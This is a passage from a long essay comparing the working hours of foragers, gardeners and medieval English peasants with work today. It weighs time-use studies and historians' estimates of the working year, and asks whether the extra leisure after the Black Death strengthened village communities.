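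The researchers then added 14 rich countries, from Turkey to the United States, where people had kept time diaries. Across all 22 populations, the model predicts that as work becomes fully commercial, men's working hours rise from 46 to about 56 a week and women's from 54 to about 56. The gap of about eight hours between the sexes disappears because men work more, while women's hours do not fall. In an MIT Sloan article, Bhui points out that some influential earlier studies had ignored housework and food processing, which take up much of women's time.

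These results support a connection between markets and men's hours, but the data have gaps. Few people in the small societies did only commercial work, so the upper end of each line is partly guesswork. Nobody observed people at night either. The anthropologists thought that people did little after dark, and Bhui and colleagues calculate that the missing observations could hide at most about four hours of work a week, too few to explain the rise in men's hours.

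The data also cannot establish cause and effect. Men may work more because markets offer things worth buying, or men who like to work may look for markets. Differences in how commercial the 22 populations' work is account for only about a quarter of the variation in men's hours between them, and about a twentieth of the variation in women's.

The main weakness of the evidence about foragers is that only the Efe came close to foraging full-time. They worked the second-fewest hours of all the populations, which fits Sahlins's argument, but one group cannot represent all foragers. The others were gardeners, herders and farmers, so their hours are better evidence about villages than about forager camps.

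Longer hours also don't necessarily mean harder work. Bhui and colleagues estimated that men in subsistence societies used at least as much energy as men in commercial work, and possibly more. So a man who leaves the forest to work in a shop may work longer hours but be less tired.

### The Hadza, the Tsimane and the return on an hour's work

Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, measured how long people work for their food to learn how humans, compared with other great apes, feed their large brains and many children. They used tens of thousands of spot checks of the Hadza, who hunt and gather, and of the Tsimane of Bolivia, who also clear and burn forest plots to grow crops. Some people wore portable devices that measured their breathing, to show how much energy each task took. The researchers also collected published figures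 for 14 foraging societies and 22 that live mainly from gardens.

Hadza men worked about 50 hours a week and women about 40. In the other foraging societies, men averaged 33 hours and women 28. Kraft and colleagues conclude that these figures contradict the idea that foragers work 15 hours a week, which is right if the 15 hours are meant to cover all the work of feeding a household. But the Hadza figures include making tools, fetching firewood and water, and preparing food. They also include eating, which most people would not call work. The figures for most other societies leave out tools, firewood, water and meals, and include food processing where the original studies allowed it. As one would expect, they fall between Lee's 17 hours for getting food and his 36 hours for getting food and doing housework. All of Kraft and colleagues' figures leave out childcare.

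On farming, they reach a different conclusion from the Agta study. Foragers spent an average of 4.5 hours a day getting food and gardeners 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups varied widely, foragers from 2.6 to 7 hours a day and gardeners from 1.8 to 8.5, so knowing how a people gets its food is little help in predicting how long it works.

The two studies can both be right, because they compare different kinds of farming. A family that plants a forest garden can decide when to stop. The Agta's farm work was mostly planting and harvesting irrigated rice on other people's land. Irrigated rice is laborious and can yield three crops a year. Intensive farming and working for an employer seem likely to lengthen the working day more than growing food in itself does, although neither study was designed to separate these effects.

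Gardeners also produced more food per hour of work, about 2,160 kilocalories against 730 for foragers. They could have matched the foragers' output in about a third of the time, but they worked about as long and produced more. Higher productivity did not bring shorter hours, just as it has not brought the short hours Keynes forecast. Some of the extra food probably went to raising more children, since Tsimane women have about nine on average and Hadza women about six. The comparison is weaker evidence about the earliest farmers, who lacked the metal tools that both gardeners and foragers now use.

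Humans still spend much less time on food than other great apes, which spend seven or eight hours a day on it. Kraft and colleagues point out that humans are the only primates that can take a day off, because others will bring food back to camp. This agrees with Wiessner's observations of Ju/'hoansi hunters. Kraft and colleagues think the hours saved gave people time to talk and learn from one another.

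### Men's hours and women's hours

The table puts the main results side by side, in hours a week. The third column matters as much as the numbers.

| Group | Source | What counts as work | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agta, foragers who also farm | Dyble and colleagues | Work outside camp, chores, childcare | 56 | 54 |
| 22 populations, no commercial work | Bhui and colleagues | All productive activity, including childcare and learning | 46 | 54 |
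| 22 populations, only commercial work | Bhui and colleagues | The same | 56–57 | 56–57 |
| Hadza foragers | Kraft and colleagues | Food, tools, firewood, water and meals, without childcare | 50 | 40 |
| Other foragers | Kraft and colleagues | Mostly getting food | 33 | 28 |

The rows for the 22 populations are predictions from a line, since no population works only for the market. The Agta total may also be somewhat high by comparison, because Dyble and colleagues sorted all daylight hours into four categories, while Bhui and colleagues had separate categories for meals and personal activities.

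The evidence favours a modest version of the popular claim for men, who probably worked about ten fewer hours a week in societies with little commerce than men in rich countries do. It is unclear whether foragers in particular worked less than gardeners. Agta and Hadza men worked about 50 hours a week or more, although the Hadza figure includes meals, while the Efe worked fewer hours than almost everybody.

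The claim has little support for women. Women who did no commercial work still worked about 54 hours a week, about as much as women in rich countries. The gap between men and women varies more than Bhui and colleagues' averages suggest, since Agta men and women had equal leisure. But where women took on field work or wage work, they usually kept their old chores.

*Oil palm and gendered time use* (2022) compares villages in Indonesian Borneo that practise shifting cultivation with villages that have switched to oil palm, mostly as wage labour. Women in the oil palm villages worked two hours a day more, had 72 minutes less for leisure and personal activities, and slept 45 minutes less. Men's leisure and sleep were the same in both kinds of village. In both, women spent over four hours a day on housework and care, and men spent under two. The study did not follow the same families through the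 change, so some of the difference may have existed before the plantations, but the pattern matches the one among the Agta.

Paid work takes up less of the modern week than comparisons with office workers suggest. The IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026) puts the average at 43 hours a week for people with jobs but only about 25 for all adults, because four in ten have no job. The average Agta adult happens to spend about 25 hours a week on work outside camp. Men do about two-thirds of the hours of paid work worldwide and 70% of the hours of work outside camp among the Agta. According to NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time*, 71% of men and 47% of women have jobs.

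The 25 hours leave out housework and childcare for both groups. If paid work disappeared and nothing else changed, those tasks would remain, and women would still do most of them. In the small societies, they took up much of a working week for people who had never had a job. People's free time in a post-work economy would therefore depend on whether machines can also cook, clean and look after children, and whether people would want them to.

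## How many days English peasants worked: 150, 250 or 300

Historians infer how many days a year medieval English villagers worked from wage accounts, prices, labour laws and a few lists of who turned up for work, because nobody made spot checks at the time. Their estimates for the decades after 1350 range from 100 to 300 days. The popular claim that peasants worked less than we do relies on an estimate of 150 days, near the bottom of this range.

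### Where the 150 days come from

The 150-day figure comes from an unpublished 1986 paper by the economic historian Gregory Clark. He estimated that whole peasant families in the thirteenth century spent no more than 150 days a year working on their land, according to *Pre-industrial workers had a shorter workweek than today's*, an excerpt from the economist Juliet Schor's book *The Overworked American*. The estimate covers only work on the family's land, but such a family might also work for the lord or for richer neighbours, and always had work to do at home. Schor also gives figures of 120 days a year for day labourers in the fourteenth century, 175 for serfs, and 180 for farmers who were also miners.

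The 120 days come from Nora Kenyon's study of Essex in the late fourteenth century. The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, had killed almost half the population, wages were high, and many labourers refused yearly contracts and hired themselves out by the day. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb*, objects that Kenyon did not think these labourers worked only 120 days, and that she put the normal working year at 308 days. He could not get hold of Clark's paper, but he suspects that Schor picked the lowest number from it too.

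Clark has since concluded, in *The Industrious Revolution?* (2001), that medieval men typically worked a full year. In *Growth or stagnation?* (2017), he tested whether a much shorter working year was possible. Devereaux puts Clark's later estimate at 250 to 300 days.

A table accompanying Schor's excerpt undercuts the popular claim. She estimates that an average medieval labourer worked two-thirds of the year at 9.5 hours a day, or 2,309 hours. Her figure for the average American worker in 1987 is 1,949 hours, so by her estimates the medieval labourer worked about 18% more.

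The low figures spread more widely than the average. The Adam Smith Institute's *Medieval peasants really did not work only 150 days a year* quotes an opinion piece claiming that peasants had between eight weeks and half the year off. By March 2026, EconoFact's *Do current Americans work four times as many days per year* (2026) was checking a claim that Americans work four times as many days as peasants did. Since the average American works 241 days a year, that would mean peasants worked only about 60.

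### Days needed to feed a family

Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Was there an 'Industrious Revolution' before the Industrial Revolution?*, calculate how many days a year a man had to work to support his family. They price a fixed basket of bread, beans, meat, dairy products, beer, cloth, fuel and a few other basics, and add 5% for rent. A family of two adults and two and a half children needs 3.25 baskets, because a child eats half as much as an adult. They then divide the yearly cost by a man's daily wage. If the baskets cost 600 pence a year and he earned 4 pence a day, for example, he needed to work 150 days.

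Allen and Weisdorf find that farm labourers in southern England needed to work about that many days a year in the middle of the fifteenth century, when wages were high and food was cheap. The requirement reached about 305 days in 1616 as prices rose faster than wages, was about 250 in 1750, and peaked at 391 in 1818. That is more days than there are in a year, so a family at that time had to eat less or send more of its members out to earn.

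The result is the number of days a man needed to work to buy his family the basket. He worked exactly that number only if he stopped once they had it. Some medieval labourers seem to have done so. The historian Christopher Dyer, whom Allen and Weisdorf quote, thought that workers between 1349 and 1520 set themselves goals in cash or goods and "worked until they had achieved their aims". But a family that wanted more meat or a better coat would have worked longer, and the calculation would miss the extra days.

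Allen and Weisdorf compare their results with other evidence. Ian Blanchard's study of Mendip Hills farmers who also mined found that they worked 165 days in 1433, 180 in the 1530s and 259 in 1598. This is the best evidence for a short medieval working year, because it covers both farming and mining. Hans-Joachim Voth used court testimony in which witnesses said what they were doing at the time of the crime. His figures imply that farm workers worked about 231 ten-hour days a year in 1750, 343 in 1800 and 276 in 1830. The totals rise and fall with the cost of the basket, which suggests that farm labourers did adjust their work to what their families needed.

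### Yearly pay divided by the day wage

*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) estimates the working year by comparing the pay of two kinds of worker, rather than from a family budget. Some men worked for one employer all year for a lump sum plus food and lodging, and others were hired by the day. Humphries and Weisdorf argue that if men could move freely between the two arrangements, both should have earned about the same in a year. Dividing the yearly worker's total pay by the day wage then gives the number of days a day labourer had to work to match him.

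They collected 6,800 yearly payments from between 1260 and 1850. In the first decade of the fourteenth century, a yearly worker received on average 53 pence in cash plus food and lodging worth about 222 pence, a total of 275 pence. A day labourer earned 1.32 pence a day, so he had to work about 208 days to earn the same amount. In the 1370s, a generation after the plague, the yearly worker's total had risen only to 315 pence, while the day wage had more than doubled to 3.14 pence. A day labourer could then match the yearly worker's income in 100 days, or about two days a week. The same calculation gives 239 days for the first decade of the eighteenth century and 303 for the 1770s.

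The result for the 1370s depends on men being able to move freely between the two kinds of job, which they could not do after the plague. Laws tried to hold wages at their old level and push labourers into yearly contracts, where pay was slow to adjust. Yearly workers may also have accepted lower pay in exchange for security. Allowing for this, Humphries and Weisdorf estimate 130 to 140 days for the years just after the plague, which is more believable than 100.

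The assumed value of food and lodging affects the estimate even more than the laws do. Humphries and Weisdorf value them at the price of a basket much like Allen and Weisdorf's, but for one adult, and check it against cases in which employers paid cash or grain instead of board. The match is fairly good, but in the early fourteenth century the basket makes up four-fifths of the pay of a worker hired by the year. If employers gave their men only the cheaper basket that Humphries and Weisdorf use as a test, with oatmeal in place of bread and no beer, the same calculation gives about 112 days of work a year instead of 208.

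Clark used the same method but found 257 days for 1560 to 1599, while the figures in Humphries and Weisdorf's tables give between 133 and 161. The cash wages they use are similar, but they disagree about the value of a yearly worker's board. Clark puts it at about 1,390 pence a year, and Humphries and Weisdorf put it at 530 to 870. His figures come from wage scales that local magistrates set, which Humphries and Weisdorf avoid because the scales show what the law allowed rather than what employers paid.

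This table shows how the estimates for rural workers change over time, in days a year:

| Period | Allen and Weisdorf: days needed for the basket | Humphries and Weisdorf: yearly pay divided by day wage | Mendip miners and court witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300s | about 300 | 208 | – |
| 1370s | under 200 | 100 | – |
| Mid-1400s | about 150 | 128 | 165 (1433) |
| 1530s | about 180 | 146 | 180 |
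| Around 1600 | 305 (1616) | 174 | 259 (1598) |
| 1750s | about 250 | 246 | 231 (1750) |
| 1810s | 391 (1818) | 319 | 343 (1800) |
| 1830s | 285 | 338 | 276 (1830) |

The figure of 300 days a year before the plague is EconoFact's reading of Allen and Weisdorf. The columns give different numbers of days, but both calculations show the working year getting shorter after the Black Death and longer between the fifteenth century and the early nineteenth.

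### Counting who turned up

Attendance records are the most direct evidence of how many days people worked, but few exist because most employers paid for finished work and had no reason to count days. In *Industriousness and precarity*, Judy Stephenson describes some of the best, from the rebuilding of St Paul's Cathedral in London. Between 1700 and 1710, one mason's team worked about 45% fewer days from January to March than from June to August. She counted about 180 days of work a year for a team at the cathedral.

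*Days Worked and Seasonality Patterns of Work in Eighteenth Century Denmark* (Jensen, Radu and Sharp, 2019) uses the accounts of 17 manors and two households. For 250 spells of work, the accounts show both how long the job lasted and how many days the worker came, and the average is 5.6 days a week. At that rate, a labourer would work 292 days a year. But the manors hired far fewer people in winter. Jensen and colleagues assume that everybody who wanted work had it in May, the busiest month, and scale down the other months in proportion to the days of work the manors paid for. In February the manors paid for less than a fifth as many days as in May, so a labourer could expect about one day of work a week. The total for the year is then 184 days.

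This calculation leaves out any work people did elsewhere. A labourer whom the manor didn't need in February might have been threshing for a neighbour, mending his own fences or sitting at home hungry, and the accounts would look the same. The St Paul's records also leave out the work of masons who moved to another building site. One employer's records therefore give only the minimum number of days a person worked.

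Clark looked at workers with steady jobs. On an estate in Bedford, four of them averaged 291.5 days in 1647–8. Five men on a Northampton estate worked between 264 and 300 days in 1727–8, and five in Derbyshire worked between 300 and 311 in 1772. The sample is small, and employers probably chose reliable workers to keep on all year. Still, some men worked 300 days a year before the factories, and in the same century a man with a steady job could work a hundred days more than one without.

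Jensen and colleagues also applied the other two methods to Denmark. By the end of the eighteenth century, a labourer needed to work about 300 days to buy the basket and about 400 to earn as much as a yearly worker. The three methods therefore give roughly 184, 300 and 400 days. Since nobody can work 400 days in a year, the last figure means that day labourers had become much poorer than men with yearly contracts, which the method assumes cannot happen.

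### Why Clark thinks medieval men worked a full year

Clark's main argument compares the value of a day's food with the day wage. Employers sometimes fed workers and paid them less, and the difference shows what the food was worth. If a carpenter earned 4 pence without food and 2.5 pence with it, his food was worth 1.5 pence, or 38% of his full wage. In *Before the Dawn* (2021), Clark and McComb gathered such pairs of wages and found that food was worth about 41% of the day wage between 1350 and 1602, and 40% in 1834, when labourers worked at least 300 days a year.

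A man who worked 100 days a year had to live for 3.65 days on each day's wage. Even if he spent it all on his own food, a day's meals could cost no more than 27% of that wage, and he also had to pay for clothes, rent and children. Clark and McComb calculate that meals should have cost between 15% and 20% of a day's wage if medieval labourers worked only 100 to 150 days. They also find that the food that workers got in the late fifteenth century was worth almost 70% more than in 1834, which is hard to reconcile with Allen and Weisdorf's unchanging basket.

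The argument makes 100 days very unlikely for a man who lived on wages alone. It is weaker for a villager with a few acres, because he could eat his own grain on days when nobody hired him. Employers may also have served better food than people ate at home. A labourer with some land could well have worked 130 days for wages in 1370 and many more for himself, and neither side's figures rule this out.

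If labourers earned medieval wages for 300 days a year, English farms must have produced enough to pay them. Clark's argument therefore requires at least 18 million acres of ploughland in 1290. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, reply that England had under 14 million acres even in 1871, when the population was much larger. They think the working year varied from about 165 days after the Black Death to over 300 in the industrial revolution.

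Men with steady jobs probably worked 250 days or more a year in every period. Day labourers in the century after the plague probably worked fewer days than that for wages, and fewer than day labourers in 1300 or 1800. There is much less evidence of how much they worked in total, including on their own land.

### What church holidays explain

Schor estimates that holidays took up about a third of the medieval year. Devereaux estimates roughly 270 working days, since about 45 feast days and 52 Sundays leave 268. Church holidays can therefore explain why a medieval peasant worked 270 days instead of 313, but not why one would have worked only 150.

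Holy days also can't explain the changes over time. The church calendar was much the same in 1300 and in 1370, so it cannot have halved the working year in between. Reformers abolished 49 holy days in England in 1536, but Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate of days worked rose only from 146 in the 1530s to 158 in the 1540s, and was 133 in the 1570s. Allen and Weisdorf's estimate of the working days needed does rise steeply from 1536, but it is calculated only from prices and wages, so the calendar had no direct effect on it. The reform may have helped poor families by letting them work the extra days they now needed.

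People valued their holidays. When a church ordinance of 1539 cut Denmark's festivals from around 50 to 16, Danes across the country protested, and the bishop Peder Palladius called a man who sat down and drank ale on an abolished feast a "day-thief". Feast days freed people from field work, but somebody still had to milk the cows and cook the feast.

### From days to hours

Days are a poor unit for comparing peasants with office workers, because working days differed in length. Devereaux assumes about ten hours, since peasants worked from sunrise to sunset but took breaks and set their own pace. Danish rules of 1771 required similar hours from tenants who owed work to a landlord. Excluding breaks, these tenants had to work seven hours in winter, nine in spring and autumn, and eleven in summer. Schor cites medieval masons who averaged around nine hours. James Pilkington, bishop of Durham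 around 1570, complained that labourers started late, slept at noon and dropped their tools when the clock struck, but he was not a neutral observer.

Clark used the pay of threshers, who beat the grain out of the harvested stalks, to test whether people did less work in a day in earlier centuries. If a farmer paid either 12 pence a day or 3 pence a bushel, a day's work must have been about four bushels. By this measure, threshers did as much in a day in the thirteenth century as in 1850.

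The following table assumes a ten-hour day where the source gives no hours.

| Estimate | Days | Hours a day | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day labourers in the 1370s (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The popular 150 days | 150 | 12 | 1,800 |
| Danish day labourers (Jensen and colleagues) | 184 | 10 | 1,840 |
| Full-time American job | 260 | 8 | 2,080 |
| Average medieval labourer (Schor) | 243 | 9.5 | 2,309 |
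| Medieval peasant (Devereaux) | 270 | 10 | 2,700 |
| Regular farm workers (Clark) | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |

Even 150 days of twelve hours make 1,800 hours a year, only 13% less than a full-time American job, and the American figure is a little high because it doesn't subtract holidays. Devereaux's estimate of 2,700 hours is about 52 a week, more than twice what Agta adults spend on work outside camp. If he is right, men lost a great deal of free time when they moved from foraging to ploughing.

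### The work nobody paid for

All these figures count work in the fields or for an employer, and nearly all describe men. Devereaux points out that women did most of the other work a household needed to survive. They prepared food, cleaned, carried water, spun thread and made cloth, and joined the men in the fields at harvest. A Swiss preacher who visited Denmark at the end of the eighteenth century wrote that every farmer's wife and maid was knitting, even while carrying a load on her head.

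Clark notes that women and children rarely appear in farm accounts, and that much of their work, such as gathering leftover grain after the harvest, growing vegetables and keeping a cow on the common, left no trace. Women also worked for wages, and made up nearly 30% of the 818 workers Simon Penn found in prosecutions between 1352 and 1360 for taking illegally high wages.

Nobody recorded how many hours medieval women spent on housework. The closest substitute comes from small societies that anthropologists observed, where women who produced nothing for the market worked about 54 hours a week, which would be about 2,800 hours a year. English peasant women had to make cloth for a colder climate, so there is little reason to think they worked less. Higher daily wages after the plague let men work fewer days a year, but did not shorten the time it took to spin a pound of wool.

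### Rest or lack of work

A count of working days doesn't distinguish holidays from days without pay. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, allowed 290 working days a year. He set aside 45 of the remaining days for holidays and bad weather, and 30 for recovering from the ploughing and sowing. Only some of those 75 days were leisure.

The largest gap in the working year came in winter. In January and early February, builders did only the most essential tasks, mainly because there was so little daylight. Cold weather slowed trade by making roads and waterways harder to use, and farms needed fewer workers. Devereaux observes that many big festivals fell between late autumn and early spring, when there was less to do anyway. A household with a full barn could enjoy the free time, unlike a day labourer in Denmark who found only one day's work a week in February.

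People also lost time between jobs. Stephenson compares the economy before the factories to today's gig work. Masons moved from site to site and had to look for the next job. Weavers and spinners waited for materials and then for somebody to weigh and measure what they had made. Many people appear in building site records on only three or four days a week. Some were taking Monday off, a custom called "Saint Monday", and others were looking for work.

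Danish farm servants had two or three weeks off from their employer's work around Easter and again in November. They used the time to change jobs and to till the patch of land that some of them received as part of their pay. A count of days worked for an employer would therefore miss some of their work.

Wages help show whether peasants chose their idle days or couldn't find work. In the early 1300s, a yearly worker's income bought only about 1.2 of the one-adult baskets, not enough for a man and his wife. People that poor would not turn down paid work for leisure, so their idle days were probably involuntary. After the plague, wages were high and lawmakers were trying to force labourers into yearly contracts, which suggests that employers wanted more work than they could get. So many labourers of the 1370s probably chose their free days, at least outside the winter. The historian John Hatcher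 is less sure that there was enough work, and argues that a man who found 250 days of it at those wages would have been richer than many of his neighbours with land.

### The industrious revolution and the dispute over it

The economic historian Jan de Vries offered one explanation for why people may have gone from working 150 days a year in 1450 to over 300 in 1800, a change for which he popularised the term *industrious revolution* in the 1990s. He wanted to explain why lists of what English and Dutch people owned when they died grew longer from the seventeenth century on, with more books, mirrors, knives and forks, although day wages hardly rose. He argued that families worked more days, and more of their members worked for money, because there were now things worth buying.

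Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year more than doubled between the Middle Ages and the industrial revolution. The main unanswered question, they write, is whether workers chose to give up leisure for goods or had to work more because they had lost other ways to make a living, had more children to feed, or had less bargaining power.

Allen and Weisdorf think people in town and country worked longer for different reasons. Bread cost more, so farm labourers had to work more days to buy the same basic goods, which did not include tea, sugar or clocks. The pattern looks similar in Denmark, where days of work increased over the eighteenth century. Jensen and colleagues attribute this mostly to need, since a poor labourer had to work around 300 days a year just to get by.

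Clark doubts that there was an industrious revolution. From yearly and daily wages, he calculates that the working year rose only from 257 days in the late sixteenth century to about 300 in the nineteenth, and his food figures suggest that medieval men already worked a full year. Stephenson also finds the case for an industrious revolution before the factories "a bit shaky", but because she thinks few people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could have found 250 or 300 days of work. She thinks regular six-day weeks came with the factories, which required them.

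By 1750, wages in London were so high that a builder could buy the family basket with about 140 days of work a year, roughly what a farm labourer had needed three centuries earlier. Voth's evidence from court witnesses suggests that Londoners outside farming still worked about 306 days. If so, builders used their higher wages to buy more goods, whereas labourers after the Black Death had used much of theirs to work fewer days. But the masons at St Paul's worked only about 180 days a year at the cathedral, and if other builders did the same, most of the gap between the days they needed to work and the days they worked disappears.

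## The English village after the Black Death: did lighter work strengthen the community?

The Black Death offers a rough test of whether lighter work strengthens a community, because survivors could earn more in a day. Gregory Clark finds that a day's pay in the fifteenth century bought about a third more than in 1850. By some estimates, though not his, day labourers could then live on half a year's work or less. If lighter work strengthens communities, village life should have become stronger after 1350.

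This is a rough test because much else changed at the same time. Survivors took over dead neighbours' land, and a family with a bigger holding may have worked as hard as before, though now for itself. Lords also lost much of their power over their tenants. So if village life did change, the cause could have been more land or more freedom rather than more leisure.

### What tied villagers to one another

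In much of England a family's land lay in strips scattered across a few huge, unfenced fields. After the harvest everybody's animals grazed the stubble together, so neighbours had to sow and reap at about the same time and agree on when to let the cattle in. They also shared pasture, and in some places woods or marsh. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey explained the scattered strips as insurance, since hail or flooding that damaged one field would leave the others unharmed. She thought peasants had no other way to share risk. Richardson (2005) argues in *The Prudent Village* that they had two others. Members of parish guilds helped each other through misfortune, and customary poor laws transferred resources to villagers who had been unlucky. Farmers with a surplus gave because they expected help in return, much as the Ju/'hoansi did with their gifts.

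Villagers managed many of their common affairs in the manor court, which belonged to the local lord. Gibbs (2023), in *The Changing Role of Manorial Officers and Manor Courts*, describes how the lord's steward gave a jury of tenants a list of offences to look out for. The jurors inspected drains, hedges and roads, gathered information, and reported offenders at the next session, where a report usually settled the matter and led to a fine. Tenants also used the court to make by-laws about grazing and harvesting, and to sue each other over debts, which made it safer to lend to a neighbour. Old people relied on the court too. Elaine Clark (1982), in *Some Aspects of Social Security in Medieval England*, found private pension agreements in court records, in which an ageing tenant typically handed over land in return for food and lodging.

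About half of all tenants before the plague were serfs, according to Gibbs's *Manorial Officeholding and Unfreedom*. A serf needed the lord's permission to move away and owed him unpaid work in place of rent. Brown and Owen, in *Medieval peasants enjoyed a surprising range of sick, annual and bereavement leave*, put this work at one to three days a week, depending on the size of the holding. On the estates of Ramsey Abbey, sick tenants could miss this work for up to a year and a day, and one, Richard Colleson, was absent for the whole of 1347–8. Elsewhere sick tenants got a fortnight, a month or nothing. Lords also fined serf women for sex outside marriage.

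### Ales and guilds

The best evidence for a rich social life in this period comes from ales. An ale was a party where guests paid for their drink and the profit went to a cause. Church ales raised money for the parish, help-ales for a neighbour in trouble, and bride-ales for a couple about to marry. The historian Judith Bennett has argued that help-ales let villagers support a poor neighbour without humiliating him, because they were buying drink rather than giving alms.

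Blair (1940) counted ten church ales at Bassingbourn in Cambridgeshire in the year 1497–8, and found no sign that the Church limited their number. Chick, in *Church Ales in the Middle Ages*, describes the parties in Reading, a town with two parishes that stretched into the countryside. At Hocktide, soon after Easter, the women of the parish captured men and held them to ransom, and the next day the men captured the women. The ransoms went to the parish. At Whitsun a parishioner played king, and people danced and feasted in the churchyard.

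Ronald Hutton's *The Rise and Fall of Merry England* traces a growth in church ales and similar festivities between the plague and the early sixteenth century, which fits the idea that people with more free time built a livelier community. But churchwardens' accounts, the main source for ales, are rare before the fifteenth century. Nobody can count the ales held before the plague, so some of the apparent growth may only reflect an increase in record-keeping. High wages also gave people more to spend on drink, whether or not they worked fewer days.

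The later history of ales suggests that leisure was not the cause. Blair notes that they continued well into the seventeenth century, though Allen and Weisdorf estimate that by 1616 a farm labourer had to work twice as many days to feed his family as in the mid-fifteenth century. People evidently didn't need a short working year to hold an ale, but they did need a reason, which was often to mend a leaking roof. Chiltern Open Air Museum's *Church Ales* says that parishes arranged some ales only when they needed money, at a time when local taxes didn't yet pay for such things.

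Guilds are similarly ambiguous evidence. Their members feasted together, but Richardson argues that farmers joined to insure themselves against losing a crop.

### People who left

Some villagers were drinking together, but others were moving away. Briggs (2023) reports in *Current trends and future directions in the rural history* that Mark Bailey has found that important features of serfdom disappeared faster after 1348–9 than historians had thought. Land was empty and employers were short of workers, so a tenant who disliked his terms could find better ones elsewhere.

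Some villages never recovered. By 1968 the historian Maurice Beresford and the archaeologist John Hurst had listed more than 2,000 deserted medieval villages in England. In *Excavations and Documents*, Christopher Dyer confirms from court records that the number of households at Caldecote in Hertfordshire fell substantially in the fourteenth century. Plague deaths explain only part of such losses. The British Agricultural History Society's *How peasants made the rural landscape*, which presents Dyer's research, describes peasants who gave up their houses because they wanted to live elsewhere, and neighbours who were happy to take over the land. Some lords later evicted the remaining tenants, but many inhabitants had already left.

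Higher pay and more freedom weakened some people's ties to the village. When they left, their neighbours gained land but had fewer people to share the common tasks with.

### Fines for working too little

The clearest evidence on leisure comes from Downham, a village in the Cambridgeshire fens. Gibbs examines its court rolls and those of four other manors in *Manorial Officeholding and Village Governance*. Anyone with rights in the fen could fish there and cut peat for fuel, so a labourer could live partly off the fen and turn down work. Between 1375 and 1429 jurors reported several people for doing this.

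The court tried to stop them. A by-law of 1388 banned anyone from gathering leftover grain at harvest if he could earn a penny and a midday meal a day. Even counting the meal, that was less than the average day labourer's wage in the 1370s, about three pence. From 1411, anyone who went into the fen or left for another village during the harvest faced a 40-pence fine. John Haukyn had already paid 40 pence, nearly thirteen days' wages, in 1378 for taking his cart elsewhere in search of better pay.

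The court could punish people for having company for the same reason. In 1491 it fined Simon Jacob for having other tenants' servants at his house at night, because they then stopped working for their masters. He paid only two pence, but the court threatened a fine of 120 pence if he or anyone else did the same in future.

These by-laws helped tenants with enough land to need hired hands, at the expense of neighbours who had only their labour to sell. Gibbs doubts that the by-laws worked well, and there were few cases. But they show that some people at Downham chose to work less, and that the leading villagers used the community's institutions against them.

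### Surveillance and exclusion

Jurors policed speech as well as working habits. In the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries they reported women as scolds (quarrelsome gossips) and villagers of both sexes for insulting others in the tavern. At Downham in 1391 the court ordered two women, Alice Page and Beatrix Wysbech, to leave the village as scolds. Ten years later a man paid a fine for taking Page in. The jurors were always men, and they often accused women.

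Some of this policing protected people. John Veyse of Downham threatened his neighbours with a knife so often that they were afraid to go out to work in the fields. The court ordered his imprisonment in 1417, but a year later jurors reported him for drawing his knife during football.

Enforcement varied from place to place. Over the same decades, jurors at Downham, Worfield and Fordington regularly made such reports, those at Horstead made few, and those at Cratfield made none that survive. Gibbs links the new concern with quarrels to the upheaval after the plague. If that is right, the extra policing reflects friction among neighbours as much as closeness.

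Access to the commons was also unequal. At Downham in 1381, the holder of a full standard farm could cut 20,000 turves, the holder of half a farm 10,000, and a cottager 5,000. In 1441 the court closed one of the commons to residents who held neither a cottage nor land from the lord. When the population grew again, villagers turned against newcomers. Between 1616 and 1649, jurors at Worfield reported 52 cases of people taking in lodgers who might one day need poor relief.

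### Strong communities or early individualists

Historians disagree about how united English villages were before the Black Death. In the 1960s and 1970s, scholars in Toronto used court rolls to reconstruct village life, and described the court as a nearly democratic way for a close-knit village to run itself. Later historians questioned both their evidence and their reading of it. Dyer's *The English Medieval Village Community and Its Decline* (1994) examines whether villages became less united after 1350, and whether they had been as united before then as people assume.

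The anthropologist and historian Alan Macfarlane went much further in *The Origins of English Individualism* (1978), arguing that England was never a peasant society of the kind in which a family and its plot belong together for generations. In *Individualism reconsidered, or the craft of the historian*, Macfarlane (1987) argues again that by 1300 at the latest, land in England belonged to individuals, not families. Owners could sell it, children had no automatic right to it, and court rolls show frequent sales to people outside the family.

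Many medievalists were furious about Macfarlane's book. The historian David Herlihy called it "a silly book", according to Ryan's *English Individualism Revisited*, and Hilton, in *Individualism and the English Peasantry*, dismissed it as a pastiche of selective quotations. Their better arguments concern control over villagers. Hilton stressed that lords severely restricted what serfs could do with land, and Lawrence Stone objected that manor courts could tell people when, where and what to sow. Macfarlane answered that the courts he had studied did regulate farming but also let tenants buy and sell.

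Both sides can be right, because a man could sell his strips to a stranger, who then had to follow the same grazing rules as everyone else. Macfarlane's evidence counts against the idea that villages depended on family land, but it doesn't show that neighbours could ignore each other. It also helps explain why so many people left after the plague, since tenants who already treated land as something to sell had less reason to stay on a particular plot.

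### Light work, shared land and the difficulty of leaving

Wages rose across England after the plague, but villages did not all respond in the same way. The five manors Gibbs studied differed in how much land their people shared, and their rule-making varied more closely with the amount of shared land than with wages.

| Manor | Shared land | By-laws in the surviving rolls | When communal business became a large part of the court's work |
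|---|---|---|---|
| Downham, Cambridgeshire | Extensive fen | 52 | From the start of the records |
| Fordington, Dorset | Extensive common pasture | 82, all but one from the 1490s or later | 1490s |
| Worfield, Shropshire | Separate commons for about 25 hamlets | Many, mostly for single hamlets | 1550s |
| Horstead, Norfolk | Pasture, until 1599 | Very few | From the start of the records |
| Cratfield, Suffolk | Small greens; most fields enclosed by 1300 | Very few | 1490s |

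If leisure had produced collective life, communal business should have grown with the high wages of the late fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. At three of the five manors it became important only at the end of that period or later. Even this late rise may be partly misleading, because the share of communal business also goes up when lords bring fewer cases. Downham was the only manor with a burst of by-laws soon after the plague, but several of them were used to make people work.

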